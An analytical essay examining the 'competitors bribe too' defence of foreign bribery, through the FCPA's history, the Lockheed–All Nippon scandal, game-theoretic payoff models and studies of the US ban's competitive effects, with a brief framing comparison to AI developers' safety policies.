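# Paying bribes because competitors do: the level-playing-field argument and what it implies for AI safety standards

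## Foreign bribery and the argument from rivals' bribes

Foreign bribery is giving something of value to an official of another country to win or keep business. The temptation is common where governments are the customer, as they often are for aircraft, power stations and telephone networks. Companies that have had to explain such payments have often said that their competitors were paying bribes and that refusing would only have lost them the sale.

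That defence is a form of the level-playing-field argument, which holds that a firm is at an unfair disadvantage if it alone obeys a rule, so it may do what its rivals do or the rule should lapse. Governments use the argument too. In February 2025, President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, citing harm to American economic competitiveness (Weiss, 2025, *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*). Some artificial intelligence developers use a similar argument in published safety policies that make their own safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. Bribery is a much older case, and after nearly fifty years of statutes and prosecutions, we can compare what firms said with what happened.

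### Bribes, extortion payments and facilitating payments

The usual legal definition comes from the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), a treaty drafted within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members include most of the large exporting countries. Its first article covers anyone who intentionally offers, promises or gives an undue advantage to a foreign public official, directly or through a go-between, so that the official will act, or hold back from acting, in a way that brings the payer business or some other improper advantage. For example, a company that wants to build a refinery hires a "consultant", who passes part of his commission to senior people at the oil ministry. The advantage need not be cash. The U.S. Department of Justice and SEC, in *A Resource Guide to the U.S.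 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2020), list sports cars, fur coats and school fees for officials' children. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets.)

A firm makes an extortion payment to avoid a wrong that an official threatens, whereas it pays a bribe to gain an advantage it has no right to. The standard example of extortion, which Congress used in 1977, is money paid to keep an oil rig from being dynamited. American law excuses that payer, on the ground that someone acting under an imminent threat of physical harm has no corrupt intent, but it does not excuse a payer who faces only economic pressure. In *United States v. Kozeny*, a case about bribes in the privatisation of Azerbaijan's state oil company, the court reasoned that a businessman told to pay for a contract could have walked away, whereas the people on the rig could not. The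 distinction is less clear in practice, because a bidder has no right to a contract but does have some claim to a fair hearing, which an official who listens only to paying bidders withholds. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) accept that the official has sometimes pressed the briber and been the more active of the two, but the payment is still an offence.

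A facilitating payment is a small payment to speed up a routine act that an official already has to perform. If the official can choose whether to perform the act, the payment is a bribe. The U.S. Department of Justice and SEC illustrate the difference with a mining company that needs a road to the port. Its agent gives a clerk a small sum to stamp the permit applications promptly, which is lawful under the American statute because the clerk must stamp them once the company has paid the filing fee. The agent also gives a modest sum to the director of natural resources to let the road run through a protected wetland, saving the company $1 million and six months. This payment is a bribe despite its size. Countries differ on whether facilitating payments are legal. The OECD commentaries exclude small ones from the treaty's offence, while calling them corrosive, but Britain's Bribery Act of 2010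 makes no exception for them, as the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* notes.

### What the American law forbids, and to whom

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which Congress passed in 1977 after learning how widely American companies had been paying officials abroad, was the first law to make foreign bribery a crime. It forbids offering, promising, authorising or paying anything of value to a foreign official, with corrupt intent, to get or keep business. A bribe does not have to succeed to be illegal. A New York property broker was convicted under the Act after promising $2.5 million for an official and giving $500,000 of it to a middleman, who turned out not to know the official and kept the money. The Act applies to American citizens, residents and companies. It also applies to foreign companies that list shares in the United States or must file reports with the SEC, and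 923 foreign companies were on the SEC's register at the end of 2015. Since 1998 it has also covered other foreigners who do something to further a bribe while on American soil. A competitor with none of these ties, such as a private European firm that arranges everything from home, is not covered. Separate provisions require listed companies to keep accurate books, so recording a bribe as a consulting fee is a separate violation.

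Prosecutors still use the FCPA. On October 30, 2026, the Justice Department announced a guilty plea by a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft-maintenance company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). But the FCPA covers only those who pay bribes. In December 2023 Congress passed the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which covers the officials who take them. The first case under that law, described in WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026), shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a facilitating payment. Prosecutors allege that Honduras's former consul general in Atlanta took bribes from a Tennessee company that charged clients about $300 each to book consular appointments, a fee that also covered the bribe. Nobody has publicly charged the company.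 WilmerHale suggests that prosecutors may have seen its payments as facilitating ones, which the FCPA exempts but the 2023 law does not. Yet the indictment also alleges that the consul general allowed appointments she would otherwise have denied, which sounds like more than a routine service.

### Five claims inside one argument

People who say their rivals' bribes left them no choice are usually making several claims at once, and evidence for one may not support the others.

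The simplest version of the argument is that a firm loses the contract if it refuses to bribe. For this to be true of a particular tender, the official must take bribes, a rival must be offering one, and the firm must otherwise have had a real chance of winning. National totals are much harder to establish. The White House (1998) repeated an estimate that American companies were losing $30 billion of international contracts a year. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report No. 105-277* (1998) acknowledged that nobody could calculate the losses with certainty. It instead gave a Commerce Department count of significant bribery allegations against foreign firms, which covered about 180 contracts worth nearly $80 billion since mid-1994. That is roughly $20 billion a year, including any contracts that an American firm would have lost on price. The count does not refute the larger figure, because the Department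 presumably never heard of many bribes, but neither number measures what American firms lost by refusing to pay.

Another claim is that refusing changes nothing, since somebody will bribe the official anyway. This claim is about the outcome for everyone else, not the firm's own loss. It holds if the official gains as much, at the same expense to the public, whichever firm pays. That could be true of a single tender but false of a whole market, if enough refusals made it less profitable for officials to ask for bribes.

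Another complaint is that it is unfair for one firm to follow a rule that its competitors do not. A company can make this complaint even if it hasn't lost any sales. The White House objected that American businesses faced criminal penalties for bribery while their foreign competitors did not, and that some governments even let those competitors deduct bribes from their taxes. Letting every firm bribe would remove this inequality, but so would letting none, and the complaint is no reason to prefer the first.

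The claim that the firm or its jobs will not survive needs much stronger evidence than a lost contract, because a company can lose a tender, or leave a corrupt market altogether, and carry on elsewhere. The claim is persuasive mainly when a few government orders make up most of a firm's business.

Finally, some firms argue that the public gains if the better firm wins. If the company with the better aircraft refuses to bribe, the buying country gets the worse aircraft, so the company might seem to serve that country by matching its rival's bribe. The House of Representatives thought the usual case was the opposite, writing in 1977 that bribery steers business to companies "too inefficient to compete in terms of price, quality or service". Either view may be right about a given tender, and outsiders can seldom tell which. The OECD commentaries make the question legally irrelevant, because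 bribing is an offence even for the best qualified bidder. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that refusing to bribe changes nothing, since a refusal may change a good deal if the public has a stake in which firm wins. A firm that makes both claims needs to explain whether it means that a bribe will be paid regardless or that the same firm will win regardless.

### Defending a payment and attacking a law

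A firm uses the argument to defend a bribe it has paid or is about to pay. The relevant facts are who else was paying bribes for the same contract, whether the firm would have won without paying, and what losing would have meant. The law leaves almost no room for this defence. Under the OECD commentaries, a bribe is an offence whatever the "alleged necessity of the payment". Congress likewise rejected the defence that an official had demanded money as the price of a contract, since the company would still "make a conscious decision whether or not to pay a bribe". Whether the defence has moral weight is a separate question.

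A lobby uses the argument to oppose the rule rather than to excuse a particular bribe. It speaks for firms in general, including many that have never bribed anyone, and argues that legislators should repeal or soften the rule, or that prosecutors should not enforce it. American industry made this case against the FCPA for years, and Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, writes that complaints about an uneven playing field made robust enforcement politically unpopular. In the 1980s a business coalition called the Emergency Committee for American Trade helped lead a push to amend the Act, according to the Sunlight Foundation. Congress responded in 1988 with amendments that loosened the Act and also told the executive branch to press other countries to adopt similar laws. The amendments added an exception for facilitating payments and made it harder to hold a firm liable for what its agents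 did.

A company may obey the law against foreign bribery while campaigning against it, and an executive who has paid bribes may sincerely want a law that stops everyone from paying them. In a 1998 statement, the White House complained of an uneven playing field to support the OECD treaty, which would extend the ban to more firms.

### Two bidders and one contract

The argument describes a firm's position correctly in cases like the following. Two equally good firms want a contract worth 10 to whichever gets it. The official will take a bribe of 2, and only the winner pays. If neither firm bribes, each wins half the time and so expects 5. If only one bribes, it wins for certain and keeps 8, while the other gets 0. If both bribe, each again wins half the time and so expects 4.

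With no penalty, each firm does better by bribing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if the rival is honest, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival bribes. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both firms bribe and get 4 each, though they would get 5 each if both were honest. A firm in this position that says "we would stop if they stopped" is wrong about its own interests, because if the rival stopped, the firm would gain by continuing to bribe. But it does have reason to want an arrangement that stops both of them.

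Now let P be the penalty that a winning briber should expect, meaning the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost. It need not all come from a court. A firm that fears the newspapers, or simply dislikes bribing, supplies part of P itself. The firm's expected result is then:

| | Rival does not bribe | Rival bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not bribe | 5 | 0 |
| Firm bribes | 8 − P | (8 − P) ÷ 2 |

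Against an honest rival, bribing pays only if 8 − P is more than 5, so only if P is below 3. Against a rival who bribes, it pays as long as P is below 8. So when P is below 3, the firm should bribe whether or not its rival does, as before, and when P is above 8, it should never bribe. Between 3 and 8, it should do what its rival does. In that range, both firms can truthfully say "we would stop if they stopped."

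The firms may still fail to stop bribing. With a penalty P of 5, two honest firms expect 5 each and two bribing firms expect 1.5 each, but neither can safely stop first, because a lone honest bidder gets nothing. Each firm's choice depends on whether it thinks the other will bribe, and because bribes are secret, it has to guess. If it thinks the rival will bribe with probability q, bribing has the higher expected payoff when q exceeds (P − 3) ÷ (1 + P/2). That threshold is about 57 percent at a penalty of 5 and about 89 percent at 7. A firm that overestimates its rivals' corruption can therefore decide to bribe when an accurate estimate would have kept it honest.

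Fixing the bribe at 2 simplifies the example and understates what bribery can cost the firms. In the economic model of *Bribery, Secrecy, and Communication* (2025), competition between the rival firms determines the size of the bribe. If the official in this example sold the contract to the higher bidder and there were no penalty, two equal firms would outbid each other until almost all of the 10 went to him. The firms would then have even more to gain from a common rule enforced on all competitors.

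If only one country passes a law, the penalty P applies to only one bidder, A, and not to its rival, B. B therefore bribes whatever A does. If P is 5, A still bribes and expects 1.5, while B expects 4. A would stop if B stopped, but B has no reason to. If P is 9, A stops bribing and gets nothing, while B wins the contract and keeps 8 after paying the official the same bribe of 2. If both firms faced a penalty of 9, neither would bribe and each would expect 5.

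This is the strongest form of the complaint against the American ban, and on these numbers it is right about who loses. But how much A loses under the law depends on how A responds to it. According to Brewster, the executive branch deliberately under-enforced the FCPA for its first two decades. Weak enforcement means a low P, and if P is 1, an American firm that kept bribing would expect 3.5, compared with 4 if there were no law. A firm that practised unilateral restraint, keeping to a standard its rivals did not keep, would get 0 however rare prosecutions were.

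## Lockheed in Japan and the law of 1977

When the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation paid for help in selling airliners to Japan in 1972, no country had made it a crime to bribe a foreign official. Its executives later told the United States Senate that the company could not have won the business without paying. Much of what they said can be checked against testimony, a memoir and the Japanese prosecutions.

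### The sale to All Nippon Airways

Lockheed was the largest American defence contractor, but in the late 1960s it moved into civil aviation with the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied jet that nearly bankrupted it. Banks had lent $650 million for the project, $250 million of it under a federal guarantee agreed in 1971. Lockheed projected that it had to sell 300 TriStars to break even, in a market that already looked saturated. *Lockheed* (1976), by Senator Frank Church, who chaired the subcommittee that investigated the company, describes what happened next. On August 20, 1972, Lockheed's president, Carl Kotchian, checked into a Tokyo hotel to sell the plane to All Nippon Airways. He had to get the airline to postpone a decision to buy the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, and then to choose the TriStar instead.

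Kotchian later testified that within a day of arriving in Tokyo he received two requests for a bribe of 500 million yen (about $1.7 million), according to The Bend Bulletin's *A. Carl Kotchian, Lockheed chief in aerospace bribery scandal, dies*. The representatives he paid made clear that the money would go to the office of Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka. Some of Lockheed's money went through Marubeni, a trading company that had been its agent in Japan since 1959. Time's *Lockheed's Kuro Maku* reported that a Marubeni executive signed a receipt for "one hundred peanuts" when he received 100 million yen. Lockheed also had a secret agent, Yoshio Kodama, an ultranationalist with underworld ties who had spent three years in prison as a suspected war criminal.

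According to Church, Lockheed paid Kodama about $7 million for the TriStar and other services, and sent $2 million to officials through other channels. Totals differ partly because Lockheed was also selling military aircraft in Japan. Japan Press Weekly's *50 years since Lockheed bribery scandal* (2026) excerpts an editorial from the party newspaper Akahata that gives a combined figure of 3.5 billion yen for the TriStar and the P-3C patrol plane.

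All Nippon announced its choice that autumn. It ordered six TriStars for $130 million and eventually bought 21 aircraft in all, for nearly $400 million. In August Lockheed had promised the 500 million yen for Tanaka's office, but it had not yet paid. In his memoir, quoted in Tokumoto (2026), Kotchian recalled that a Marubeni director telephoned the following year to say it was time to honour the "pledge", and called again about three days later. Kotchian then arranged the money. A courier for Deak & Company, an American foreign-exchange dealer, told Tokumoto that he had flown it from Guam to Tokyo in the false bottom of a golf bag, up to 100 million yen at a time.

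### Exposure and prosecution

Lockheed denied making such payments until the summer of 1975, when its auditors refused to certify its accounts unless it acknowledged the payments. It had paid $202 million in agents' commissions since 1970, at least $22 million of it meant for foreign officials and political parties, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bribery Overseas* (1975). Daniel Haughton, Lockheed's chairman, refused to tell two Senate committees who had received the money, but Church's subcommittee obtained the documents anyway. At its public hearings on February 4 and 6, 1976, Kotchian described payments to Kodama and to Japanese officials, and others intended for officials in the Netherlands and Italy. The subcommittee withheld the officials' names and passed its evidence to their governments through the State Department.

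Haughton and Kotchian lost their jobs within days. Time reported that Japan dropped tentative plans to buy $650 million of P-3C aircraft, more than All Nippon had paid for all its TriStars. Japan did adopt the plane later. Tokyo prosecutors arrested Tanaka, by then out of office, on July 27, 1976. Sixteen people faced charges, among them the president of All Nippon and a former chairman of Marubeni. Kotchian was not charged because Japanese prosecutors had given him immunity, according to a timeline by Corporate Compliance Insights. A court convicted Tanaka in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison, but he never served the sentence. According to EBSCO's *Lockheed Is Implicated in Bribing Foreign Officials*, his constituents kept re-electing him until he retired in 1989, and his appeal was still pending when he died in 1993.

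### What Kotchian and Haughton said

Kotchian told the subcommittee that he had known the payments were going to officials, and that Marubeni had described paying as the only way to sell planes in Japan. Time's *The Big Payoff* reported that when asked why Lockheed had spent so much on Kodama, he said that Japan's political and industrial establishment was very tightly knit and that a company needed an insider to speak for it. He also admitted that Lockheed had been desperate, and argued that the payments were a small part of the price, while the profit became income for its employees, their communities and its shareholders.

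Haughton put the argument about rivals most directly, telling Church's subcommittee in September 1975, "Unless everybody plays by the same rules, it's necessary if you're going to win." When Senator Joseph Biden pressed him for evidence that competitors were paying too, Haughton could cite only "gossip" and a recent article in a French newspaper. He told a different committee that winning a contract was "pretty good evidence that the payments had to be made". But winning after paying doesn't show that the company would have lost without paying.

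### Two American rivals

Time's *Somebody Up There Likes Lockheed*, published at the time of the sale, reported that the TriStar's competitors for the All Nippon order were McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and a short-range version of Boeing's 747. Both manufacturers were American, so Lockheed was not competing against French or German companies for this order, whatever those companies were doing elsewhere.

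If refusing to bribe would have cost Lockheed the sale, it would have done so whether the rival paying the bribe was Boeing or a French company. But the rivals' nationality matters a great deal to the argument against an American law. In the example of two bidders and one contract, the law hurt the honest firm because its rival was free to ignore it. An American ban in 1972 would have covered all three manufacturers, so Congress could have set a common rule for this contest without waiting for any other government.

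There is also little evidence that Lockheed was matching its rivals' bribes. Haughton had no evidence that rivals had paid any, and Kotchian's information came from Marubeni, Lockheed's own sales agent. The rivals may still have paid bribes. *Territorial Jurisdiction Reach of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2016), a law-review comment, notes that the SEC also brought a case against Boeing in those years, though that American case is not evidence that Boeing paid bribes in Tokyo. Lockheed may have sincerely believed that it had to pay, but Marubeni was a poor source for that belief because it presumably stood to gain from the sale.

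The payments also don't seem to have been extorted. All Nippon had no obligation to buy from Lockheed and, according to Church, had been leaning towards the DC-10. Lockheed was trying to change the airline's mind, which goes well beyond asking for a fair hearing.

### Custom and survival

The appeal to Japanese custom has some basis. Time described a tradition of repaying favours, often in cash, and Tanaka's voters evidently forgave him. But those involved wrote receipts for "peanuts" and hid banknotes in golf bags, which people do not usually do when they think a payment is normal. Taking the payments was a crime under Japanese law, and Japanese prosecutors pursued the case up to a former prime minister. Church cited a columnist's report that opinion polls showed ordinary people supporting the investigation. He had reason to stress this because he was defending his own hearings, but the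 convictions do not depend on his word. A foreign company may well have needed a well-connected representative, but that would justify only hiring one, not paying the prime minister.

Kotchian's defence was partly right about survival. Lockheed was in danger, and Church accepted that 60,000 jobs seemed to depend on selling the TriStar in Japan. But All Nippon's order for 21 aircraft was 7 percent of the 300 that Lockheed needed to sell. It could help only by persuading other airlines to follow, a much less certain benefit than rescuing the company. Lockheed built about 250 TriStars, fewer than it needed to break even, and survived anyway, though nobody can say what would have happened without All Nippon's order. The danger came from Lockheed's decision to enter a crowded market and from the cost overruns on government contracts that Kotchian himself blamed, not from rivals' bribes.

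Kotchian cited the small size of the payments as a mitigating factor, but it also helps to explain why they were tempting. Even counting all of Kodama's $7 million, Lockheed spent about $9 million on a sale of nearly $400 million, a little over 2 percent. The company allegedly planned to add the bribes to the price of the planes, which would have meant that the airline paid for them.

Lockheed's payment to Tanaka's office is harder to defend than its promise to pay. By the time Marubeni asked for the money in 1973, All Nippon had chosen the TriStar. Lockheed may have feared losing later orders if it broke its promise, but it could no longer say it was paying to win the competition.

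### What other companies told the SEC

Lockheed was one of many companies found to have paid foreign officials. In 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor charged several companies with making illegal political donations in the United States. The SEC traced the money and found secret funds that some of them had also used to pay foreign officials. It sued some companies and invited others to come forward. A company that joined the voluntary disclosure programme had people uninvolved in the payments investigate the previous five years, gave the SEC's staff access to the findings, and filed a public report. It normally also had to declare that the payments had stopped, but it did not usually have to name the recipients. Joining gave no immunity, but it made a lawsuit less likely.

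In May 1976 the SEC (1976) gave the Senate an analysis of disclosures by 95 companies, including six that had reported after lawsuits. Fifty of the companies that had volunteered disclosures had paid foreign officials. Twenty-seven reported sales commissions abroad, and the SEC thought that agents had passed part of many of the unusual commissions on to officials. Drug makers and oil companies were the largest groups, with twelve each. The numbers grew as more companies came forward. At a hearing in April 1977, Representative Bob Eckhardt spoke of about 200 companies and more than $300 million. Later that year the House committee reported more than 400 companies and over $300 million. The total is best read as a rough minimum, and it covers "questionable" payments, some of which were legal where the companies made them.

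The SEC listed several purposes for the payments besides outbidding a rival. Companies paid to win government contracts, but also to get favourable treatment under tax and other laws, to get low-level officials to do their jobs, and to support political parties. The SEC alleged that General Tire had paid to help get a foreign government's approval for a price increase, in connection with payments by five other major tyre companies. That would not have been self-defence against competitors, since they were paying for the same thing.

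Nineteen companies said that stopping the payments would have no material effect on their revenues or overall business. The SEC took this as a sign that American firms could compete without bribes, but warned that the data allowed no definite conclusion. The caution was justified, because a company writing to its shareholders has every reason to say that its sales do not depend on bribery, and a large company can lose several contracts without a material effect on its total revenue. Some companies reported that the business related to their payments was worth 20 to more than 100 times the payments themselves, but the SEC could not tell how much of that business they would have won without the payments.

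### Disclosure or a criminal ban

Congress heard the complaint about uneven rules as early as October 1975, when the Senate Finance Committee held hearings on a resolution, sponsored by Senators Ribicoff, Long and Church, that aimed to let American companies compete abroad without being coerced or induced into bribery. Haughton had asked the Senate to forget the past and make new rules, which Lockheed would obey along with everyone else. Some executives wanted a law for their own protection. Bob Dorsey, a former chairman of Gulf Oil, which had given $4 million to South Korea's ruling party, testified that a ban would have made it easier for Gulf to refuse. Such a legal excuse helps most when an official is pressing a company that already operates in his country. It helps less in a tender, where he can turn to another bidder.

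Few people in Washington defended the payments; they disagreed mainly about the remedy. The SEC Historical Society's *Illicit Payments and Slush Funds* describes three competing approaches. The SEC cared most about honest accounts, because nearly every case it had seen involved false or inadequate records. President Ford set up a task force under Elliot Richardson, his commerce secretary, and then proposed a Foreign Payments Disclosure Act, which would have made companies report their payments without making foreign bribery a crime. One argument for this approach was that American prosecutors might struggle to prove what had happened in another country. Senator William Proxmire wanted a criminal ban. The Senate passed one in September 1976, but the House ran out of time.

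Disclosure was a weak answer to Haughton, because if bribery remained lawful so long as companies reported it, a firm that thought its rivals were paying would still have reason to pay. The SEC's own programme allowed for this, and expected a company that meant to keep paying to disclose its payments in greater detail. The House committee also considered a ban simpler, since companies would not have to file reports and the government would have less to police. The bill that Eckhardt's subcommittee took up in 1977, printed in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Unlawful Corporate Payments Act of 1977*, set fines of up to $1 million for companies and prison terms of up to five years for individuals. It exempted payments to clerks and other officials with purely routine duties.

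Eckhardt answered the fear of lost business by denying that companies needed to pay bribes. He quoted testimony from the SEC's chairman, Roderick Hills, that in every industry where bribery had come to light, companies of equal size were saying they saw no need for it. Eckhardt added that a substantial number of the disclosed bribes were paid to beat other American companies. This second point is stronger, because Hills was relying on what companies said about themselves, and companies of the same size may sell in different countries. If American companies were often bribing to beat each other, as the SEC's files indicated, a ban would often bind every serious bidder, and American industry as a whole would lose nothing when one company stopped paying.

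That answer did not cover contests with foreign firms, and some of those firms certainly paid bribes. Time reported that Heckler & Koch, a West German arms maker, had beaten a Belgian bidder for a rifle contract in Colombia in the 1960s by giving $200,000 to the officers who approved the weapon. An American company in the Belgian firm's place would have had a real grievance, and an American statute would not have helped it.

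Gutterman (2012), in *Easier Done Than Said*, argues that Congress meant to hold American business to a high standard even if that made it less competitive, and that after Watergate no politician could defend bribery in public. This explains the vote well, but in public the ban's supporters mostly said it would do little harm to American competitiveness. President Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which combined the criminal ban with the SEC's accounting rules, on December 19, 1977, and called bribery "ethically repugnant and competitively unnecessary" (Corporate Compliance Insights). He was probably right that it was competitively unnecessary in sales like the one to All Nippon, which had three American bidders, but Congress had little evidence either way about sales with a French or German bidder.

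## The United States bans foreign bribery alone, 1977 to 1997

For twenty years after Carter signed the FCPA, the United States was the only large exporting country that made foreign bribery a crime. Gutterman notes that roughly half of the OECD's members, including France and Germany, let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. If acting alone was costly, American companies should have lost business in corrupt countries after 1977, and more of it than companies from elsewhere.

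### American business in corrupt countries

In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), the economist James Hines used four separate indicators and found that American business activity in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the ban had weakened American firms' competitive position without making bribery much less important in international business. His conclusion would support two claims in the level-playing-field argument, that a firm loses by refusing to bribe and that its refusal changes nothing.

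The fall is better established than what Hines concluded from it. His sample covered only American multinationals, so it cannot show whether foreign companies were pulling back from the same countries at the same time. Many poor countries had debt crises in the 1980s, which would have put off investors of any nationality. Hines also inferred the importance of bribery from the fall in American activity and did not measure what other firms were paying.

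In 2000, Shang-Jin Wei compared American investors with those from other OECD countries and found that the Americans avoided corrupt countries no more than the others did, according to the literature review in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on Competitiveness* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2017). Both results could be right. If American companies had been unusually active in corrupt countries before 1977, the ban might have brought them down to the level of everyone else. Losing that lead would be a weaker complaint than falling behind competitors.

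Trade figures showed no sign of harm either. Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, compared American industry's market share in countries where the Act was reportedly a serious obstacle to trade with its share in other countries, and found no difference. But a national market share includes many goods that no official has to approve. American aircraft makers could have lost several large orders without much effect on a total that also included grain and machine parts.

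Later studies disagree too, and some fit the argument badly. If the trouble was that America acted alone, the damage should have been greatest before 1997 and eased once other countries passed similar laws. But Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra (2008) found that American investors began investing less in corrupt countries only after the OECD treaty. Anne Lippitt (2013) found no significant relationship between prosecutions under the Act and the growth of American investment abroad, whereas Brad Graham and Caleb Stroup (2016) found that American firms bought fewer foreign companies after enforcement actions.

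One explanation is that companies respond more to enforcement than to the law itself. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) studied the mid-2000s, when American authorities began pursuing bribery abroad much harder and worked more closely with foreign regulators. Investment in countries with a high risk of corruption fell, at least as much among foreign firms as among American ones. Companies evidently pull back when bribery becomes riskier, whether or not their rivals face the same risk.

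### What companies told the GAO

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 250 companies chosen at random from Fortune's list of the thousand largest American industrial firms, and 185 replied. GAO's *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981) reports that 67.7 percent of those who answered a question about the Act's effect on their total overseas business said it had made little or no difference. Another 19.6 percent reported "somewhat of a decrease" and 12 percent a moderate decrease. Only 0.6 percent, presumably a single company, reported a great decrease.

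Larger companies were more likely to report losing business: about 42 percent of respondents from the top 500 did, compared with 25 percent from the second 500. Respondents thought aircraft and construction companies were most likely to suffer, so GAO sent extra questionnaires to leading firms in those industries. Of the 28 that replied, 54 percent said the Act had hurt their overseas business. The sample was not random, but the result is plausible because governments are often the customers in these industries.

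The survey measured opinions, and many respondents wanted a looser law. GAO's staff visited 27 companies to check their answers against records, but on questions of opinion they could only ask respondents to reconsider. Two-thirds reported no effect, but that does not show that companies lose little business by refusing to bribe. The main sample included 22 food companies and only four in aerospace, and a company that had never needed to bribe anyone would have lost nothing from the ban.

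More than 60 percent of respondents said that, other things being equal, an American company could not compete against a foreign one that was bribing. Yet only about a third had lost any business. Most respondents seem to have either seldom faced a rival that bribed or offered something that offset the bribe.

Some of the reported losses had little to do with rivals' bribes. Almost all the companies that had lost business said the Act had discouraged foreign buyers and agents from dealing with them. The Act made a company liable if it had "reason to know" that its agent would pass money to an official, and more than 55 percent of the companies reporting losses thought this provision was not clear enough. GAO cited a 1980 government report describing companies that had left joint ventures for fear of what their partners might do, or had lost contracts because they took so long to investigate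 their sales agents. A treaty binding French and German firms to the same vague rule would have spread these losses among more firms without reducing the total.

Gutterman repeats a muddled version of the survey's results, in which 55 percent of the firms polled opposed the Act's provisions, or at least thought they lost business because of them. In GAO's report, the 55 percent are companies that thought complying with the accounting rules cost more than it was worth. The SEC took the survey as evidence that the Act had reduced bribery "without serious losses of overseas business". That fairly describes the average respondent but not the aircraft makers. In Senate testimony that May, Scantlebury (1981), a GAO director, said that no quantifiable evidence of the Act's effect on foreign business was available. He added that more than 70 percent of respondents believed the Act had reduced questionable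 payments by American companies.

### Counting lost contracts

In 1979 a White House task force on obstacles to exports estimated that the Act cost $1 billion a year in lost trade. Officials at the SEC and the Justice Department told reporters that much of the task force's draft reflected intense lobbying by business. According to GAO, the task force considered 14 obstacles to exports and could not isolate the effect of any one of them. American exports had meanwhile risen, even to the places where the task force thought the Act had done the most harm. A Commerce Department official replied that a weaker dollar explained the rise and that exports would otherwise have grown much more, but neither side could show what they would have been without the Act.

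By the 1990s the figures were much larger. The White House quoted $30 billion a year, and the Commerce Department counted roughly $20 billion a year from allegations against foreign firms. Some of these allegations presumably came from losing bidders, who may have preferred to believe they lost to a bribe even when they lost on price.

A more serious problem is that the count includes the full value of each contract. Suppose that one American and two foreign firms, all equally good, bid for each contract, and that the winner makes a 10 percent profit. The American firm would have a one-in-three chance of winning, so $20 billion of tainted contracts a year would cost American firms about $6.7 billion in expected sales and $670 million in expected profit. The three bidders and the 10 percent are made up, but any realistic numbers would produce a similarly large reduction.

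Even that may be too high, because a company that loses one contract can bid for another. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt (2012), in *Transparency and Business Advantage*, argue that the loss is the difference between the profit on the corrupt contract and the profit on whatever the firm does instead. They imagine four countries that each need one road, and two equally efficient construction firms whose costs rise as they take on more work. If every country is honest, each firm builds two roads. If officials in two of the countries demand bribes and only one firm will pay, that firm wins those two contracts and the honest firm still builds two roads in the other countries. If the honest firm is more efficient and would have won three of the four contracts without bribery, it loses one, although half the market is closed to it.

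Rose-Ackerman and Hunt's reasoning is a useful corrective, but it depends on costs that rise with each contract and on there being enough honest customers. Neither was true of Lockheed. An aircraft maker spends enormous sums on a design before it sells anything, so each extra sale makes the programme more viable, and only a few airlines are looking for a wide-bodied jet in a given year. The reasoning fits road builders much better than the aircraft industry, whose bribes led to the Act.

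People who cited the totals rarely included such qualifications. In August 2002, Oil & Gas Journal's *The US anticorruption record in principle and practice* introduced another government estimate by stating flatly that American companies had "paid a high price in lost business".

### When the rival is also bound

In the earlier example of two bidders and one contract, the official simply sold the contract to whoever bribed him. Arbatskaya and Mialon model a more realistic official, who cares about both the bid and the bribe. Each of two firms decides how much effort to put into productive investment, which improves its bid, and how much into bribery. Its influence with the official is

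influence = investment^(1 − a) × bribery^a,

where *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the official gives to bribes. A firm's chance of winning is its own influence divided by the two firms' combined influence. The ban enters the model as an expected fine, which makes each unit of bribery more expensive for any firm it covers.

Given these assumptions, both firms spend the same total amount, and each spends the fraction *a* of it on bribery. They spend the most when they are evenly matched, because a little extra spending is then most likely to change the result. If one firm is far ahead, neither has much reason to spend more.

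The table applies their formulas to a contract worth 100, with an official who gives bids and bribes equal weight (*a* = 0.5). The ban makes bribery four times as expensive. In the last three rows, the American firm is the stronger bidder because productive investment costs it a quarter of what it costs its rival.

| | American firm's chance of winning | American firm's bribery | Rival's bribery |
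|---|---|---|---|
| Equal firms, no ban | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Equal firms, ban on American firm only | 33% | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| Equal firms, ban on both | 50% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| American firm stronger, no ban | 67% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| American firm stronger, ban on American firm only | 50% | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| American firm stronger, ban on both | 67% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Banning only the American firm from bribing always reduces its chance of winning. The rival's response depends on which firm was ahead. If the American firm was the favourite, the ban makes the contest closer, and the rival bribes more (12.5 instead of 11.1). If the firms were equal, the ban puts the American firm behind, and the rival bribes a little less. Both firms then also invest less in their bids, so the buying country gets a worse deal. Arbatskaya and Mialon show that the two firms' combined bribery can even rise if the official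 gives enough weight to bribes and the American firm is a much better producer.

A ban on both firms reduces bribery by both. In the table, the ban leaves the odds unchanged because the two firms are equally good at bribing. If the foreign firm were better at bribing, the same fine would shrink its advantage, and the American firm would do better than with no ban.

Influence in the model is a mathematical product, so a firm that pays no bribe has no influence and cannot win, however good its bid. The American firm in the table keeps a one-in-three chance only because it still pays smaller bribes. The model can therefore help predict what happens when a law makes companies more cautious, but not how a company would fare if it alone refused to bribe. Arbatskaya and Mialon also treat the official's appetite for bribes as fixed, though they accept that international cooperation might reduce it.

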